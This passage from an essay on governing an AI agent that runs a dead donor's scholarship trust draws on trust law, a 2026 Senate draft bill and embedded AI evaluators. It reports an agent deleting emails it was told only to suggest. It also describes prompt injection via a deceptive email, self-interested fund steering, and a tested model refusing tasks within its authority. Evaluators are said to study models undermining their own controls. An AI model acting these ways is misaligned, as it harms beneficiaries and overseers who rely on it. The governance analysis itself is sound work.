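In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for a user. The bill would cover agents that act for people on large online platforms, which the draft defines as those with more than 50 million American customers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that Warner introduced the bill on July 21 and that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

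Under the draft, the agent must show its records to the user on request. But Nora is dead, and the draft does not define "user". If the company counts as the user because it is the trustee, the company would be requesting the records from itself.

Under trust law, trustees report to the people who stand to lose from mismanagement. Nobody can name the students who might win Nora's scholarship in future, so the nearest equivalent is an annual report to Omar, the attorney general and the chemistry departments of the schools that enter students. Because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong, the bank should send statements directly to Omar.

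Reports fail most often because nobody reads them. Each spring the agent could ask Omar whether the exam is going ahead and hold the payment until he answers. That would have revealed the exam's abolition in 2031, but in an ordinary year a student could lose out because Omar missed an email.

### A flat ban on self-interested deals

Suppose the company also sells an investment fund that charges 1% a year, while a similar fund elsewhere charges 0.2%. Moving Nora's $200,000 into the company's fund would cost an extra $1,600 a year, a fifth of the scholarship.

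The U.S. Senate draft forbids an agent to manage a user's accounts in a way that would "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". A "custodial user agent" is software that a user has authorized, so read literally, the clause would not cover the extra $1,600, which would go to the company. A court might well read the clause more broadly, but someone would still have to prove the detriment. Genasci Smith and colleagues avoid the first problem by placing the duty on companies. However, they would forbid steering only if it materially undermines the user's interests, so the parties could still dispute the harm.

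The no-further-inquiry rule avoids that argument. It suits Nora's scholarship even better than Ada's family trust because future scholarship winners, unlike Ben and Cleo, can't hear the facts and consent to a deal. The company's fund probably has many close substitutes, so a ban would do little harm. But it would be stricter than current law, which lets bank trustees invest in funds they sponsor.

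Hidden deals can go undetected even when they are banned. Omar could catch some of them by comparing the fund's charges each year with those of two or three competitors.

### Approval by someone other than the agent

In February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta told her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted emails from her inbox instead, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. A written instruction is therefore weak protection, so Nora's bank should refuse to pay the winner of any other exam until Omar approves the change on the bank's own website.

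Existing proposals for approval rely on a living principal. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee 2026) considers AI systems as managers of businesses and lists owner approval of specific matters as one way to hold them accountable. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some in financial services. They reject a general requirement for human approval because it would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Omar's role is similar, except that he approves changes to somebody else's plan.

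Omar may approve whatever the agent suggests without much thought. He may also be deceived. A tutoring business could email the agent to say that its own paid exam had replaced the old one, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that language models sometimes fail to distinguish a user's instructions from outside content. If Omar sees only the agent's summary, he will know no more than the agent does, so he should call the exam board using a number he found himself.

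### Who takes over from Omar, and from the agent?

If Omar has a 5% chance each year of dying, falling ill or losing interest, the chance that he is still doing the job is about 60% after ten years (0.95¹⁰) and about 36% after twenty. Nora should therefore name a successor. An office, such as head of chemistry at a local college, will probably last longer than a person, but whoever holds it in 2050 will never have met Nora and may favor the college's own applicants.

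Omar should also be able to replace the company without proving that it did anything wrong. Rhee likewise recommends that a firm's owners keep the power to remove an AI manager. The argument for no-fault removal is stronger for software than for a bank, because an agent can get worse after an update even if nobody was careless. Omar might misuse the power, as a protector might, perhaps by threatening to move the account unless the company favors a student he knows.

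Moving the scholarship to another company could also pass on old mistakes, because some newer models continued the drift of the model they replaced. The new agent should start from Nora's own words and the bank's records, and treat the old agent's notes only as evidence of what it did.

### An expiry date

The AI agent's authority should expire every five years unless Omar or his successor renews it. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a power of attorney normally does not expire just because it is old, but that is a poor model for software that nobody may remember starting.

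Letting the agent's authority expire is different from ending the scholarship. The trust document should provide for someone to pay the award manually if the authority expires, and should name a charity to receive the money if nobody takes over within, say, two years. Otherwise an expiry date could leave $200,000 in an account that nobody can use.

Renewal serves no purpose if the overseer clicks "renew" without looking. He might look more carefully if he first had to answer a few questions, such as who won last year and whether the exam still exists.

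### What would the controls cost?

The costs below are guesses for a fund of this size, with occasional costs spread over the years between them.

| Control | Yearly cost | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account and credentials | $100 | Trust law for the account, Genasci Smith and colleagues for the credentials |
| Annual report | $200 | The Senate draft for records, but sending reports to schools is an inference from trust law |
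| Ban on self-interested deals | $100 in missed bargains | Published proposals are weaker, and the flat ban is an inference from trust law |
| Outside approval of changes | $300 | Rhee and Genasci Smith and colleagues for approval by owners or users, but approval by an overseer is an inference |
| Overseer and named successor | $600 | An inference from trust protectors |
| Replacement without fault | $200 | Rhee for removal by owners, but removal by an overseer is an inference |
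| Expiry date | $100 | Genasci Smith and colleagues for credentials, but ending the agent's whole authority is an inference |

The total is $1,600 a year, again a fifth of the scholarship. To justify that through better payments alone, the controls would have to prevent more than one award in five from being misdirected, which is unlikely if the agent is fairly reliable. They are easier to justify if they also prevent large losses, since a 1% yearly chance of losing the whole $200,000 costs $2,000 a year on average.

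Omar's time is the largest expense, so small scholarships should share an overseer. If a local foundation supervised forty of them and charged each $100, Nora's total would fall to $1,100. If she could afford only one control, she should choose the separate account, because it keeps working even if nobody is watching.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Omar can find out that an exam no longer exists, but without access to the developer he cannot tell whether the latest version of the model has a fault that affects every scholarship relying on it.

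Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but may not reveal the removed information.

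OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, naming four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are tighter, at least for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models.

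NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, though he welcomes it because it is voluntary.

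| Monitor | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | Who can limit what it publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's stated standard is that evaluators should not depend on it financially | Anthropic can require removals in set categories |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI can request removals, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
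| A certifier under the Senate draft | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decides which bodies qualify | No single agent provider or platform may supply most of its revenue | The certifier must publish its standards, but the clause does not require it to publish its assessments |
| Omar | Nora | The scholarship fund | Nobody, unless the trust document allows it |

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators, whereas Nora chose Omar to watch a company she did not control. An evaluator might go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back, as might the monitoring firms that Manne proposed for charities.

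Payment can create the same pressure. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Senate draft's limit on revenue would help only a little. A certifier with three clients, each supplying a third of its income, would satisfy the rule even though all its money came from companies it certified.

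These agreements handle censorship better than other problems. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets. But METR, Transluce and Apollo Research can all tell the public something about the limits on their work, so readers should at least learn that something is missing. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful, although the committee belongs to the organization under review.

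### Could the overseer be captured?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges wrote the post in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism, but a contract cannot remove the evaluators' social ties.

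Evaluators can also lose trust for reasons unrelated to the company. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

The company could win Omar over in more ordinary ways, such as by giving his school free software or just having pleasant staff who always return his calls. Nora could add a second overseer, but that would cost another $600 a year, and each overseer might come to rely on the other to catch problems. Publishing the annual report would be cheaper, and a teacher or a disappointed parent could then notice what Omar missed.

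This should work better for a scholarship than for an AI company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify. "The agent paid $8,000 to the top scorer in July 2030" is easy to verify from an exam result and a bank statement. Donors who want supervision after their death should write as many of their instructions as possible so that compliance is this easy to check.

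### Who could complain?

Suppose the company stops paying the scholarship in 2031, tells nobody and keeps collecting its fee. No student could show that they had lost the award, because nobody took the exam that year. Even a student who should have won in 2030 might never have heard of the scholarship.

The U.S. Senate draft tells the FTC to accept complaints from users, large platforms and agents, but a student or a school is none of these. The FTC could still investigate on its own initiative, since the draft also requires it to assess compliance regularly, but it would be unlikely to examine a single scholarship.

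Genasci Smith and colleagues do not expect private lawsuits to be enough, even when the user is alive. They would also require companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorized actions and major, harmful departures from a user's instructions. This requirement would cover an agent that gave the money to the winner of the wrong exam. It might not cover an agent that made no payment because Nora's instructions left it with no one to pay.

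Trust law's solution is to name an enforcer. Nora could give Omar an express right to sue the company, like the right held by the enforcer of a trust for a horse. She could give the same right to the schools that enter students. They have a modest interest in seeing the money paid, and there are several of them, so someone could still sue if Omar were captured. A school could bring a weak case to get the money for its own students, so schools should be able to ask a court only to enforce the terms or choose a replacement under cy pres.

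### Should the duties fall on the software or the company?

The Senate draft lists duties for the agent itself, such as acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and following the user's directions and reasonable expectations. No contract can waive these duties. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider for enforcement purposes.

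That wording could leave a gap for an agent that acts once a year. If it paid the wrong student in July 2031, one mistake would not be a pattern, and the provider's precautions might have been reasonable. The agent could not make a second mistake until July 2032, so establishing a pattern might take years unless the same fault showed up among other customers. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

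Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty of loyalty directly on developers and deployers (the companies that offer agents to users). They think this needs a statute or regulation, because agency law requires direct control, which users don't have over these companies. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can already impose fiduciary duties on a deployer without new legislation, depending on how it markets and designs the system and how users rely on it. He also argues that deployers should not be able to disclaim these duties in their standard terms of service.

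Marks's approach could help a living user who trusted an AI adviser. It is less certain to help Nora's students, who never dealt with the company or relied on anything it told them. But Nora made the company a trustee, so it already has duties of loyalty and prudence under trust law. A donor can secure those duties without waiting for Congress or the courts if she can find a company willing to accept them.

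Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. He suggests that businesses building agents on such models should accept specific duties by contract, worded so that anyone can test whether the agent keeps to them.

Greenwood turned this into 47 test scenarios, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and another language model judged its responses. It passed 33 of the consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. The results are also weak evidence of loyalty, because only three scenarios let the scorer for conflicts of interest check whether a seller's payment influenced the agent. The agent passed all three, but one that gave in to such payments 30% of the time would still pass three independent tests about a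 third of the time.

The model sometimes failed by refusing tasks within its authority because it treated them as possibly unauthorized. Nora's agent might similarly withhold the 2029 award because the exam had a new name. Anyone adapting these tests for a scholarship should therefore include a renamed exam, where the agent should pay, as well as an abolished one, where it should stop.

Written duties for the agent help in testing it, but only a company can compensate the fund if the agent breaks them. Kolt likewise includes liability among the principles for governing AI agents. But companies can disappear. If Nora's company had failed in 2030, nobody would have been running the agent when the exam ended, and a judgment against the company might have been worthless. The $200,000 would have been safe from the company's creditors, but Omar would have needed his own access to the bank records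 and a copy of Nora's instructions to restart the scholarship.
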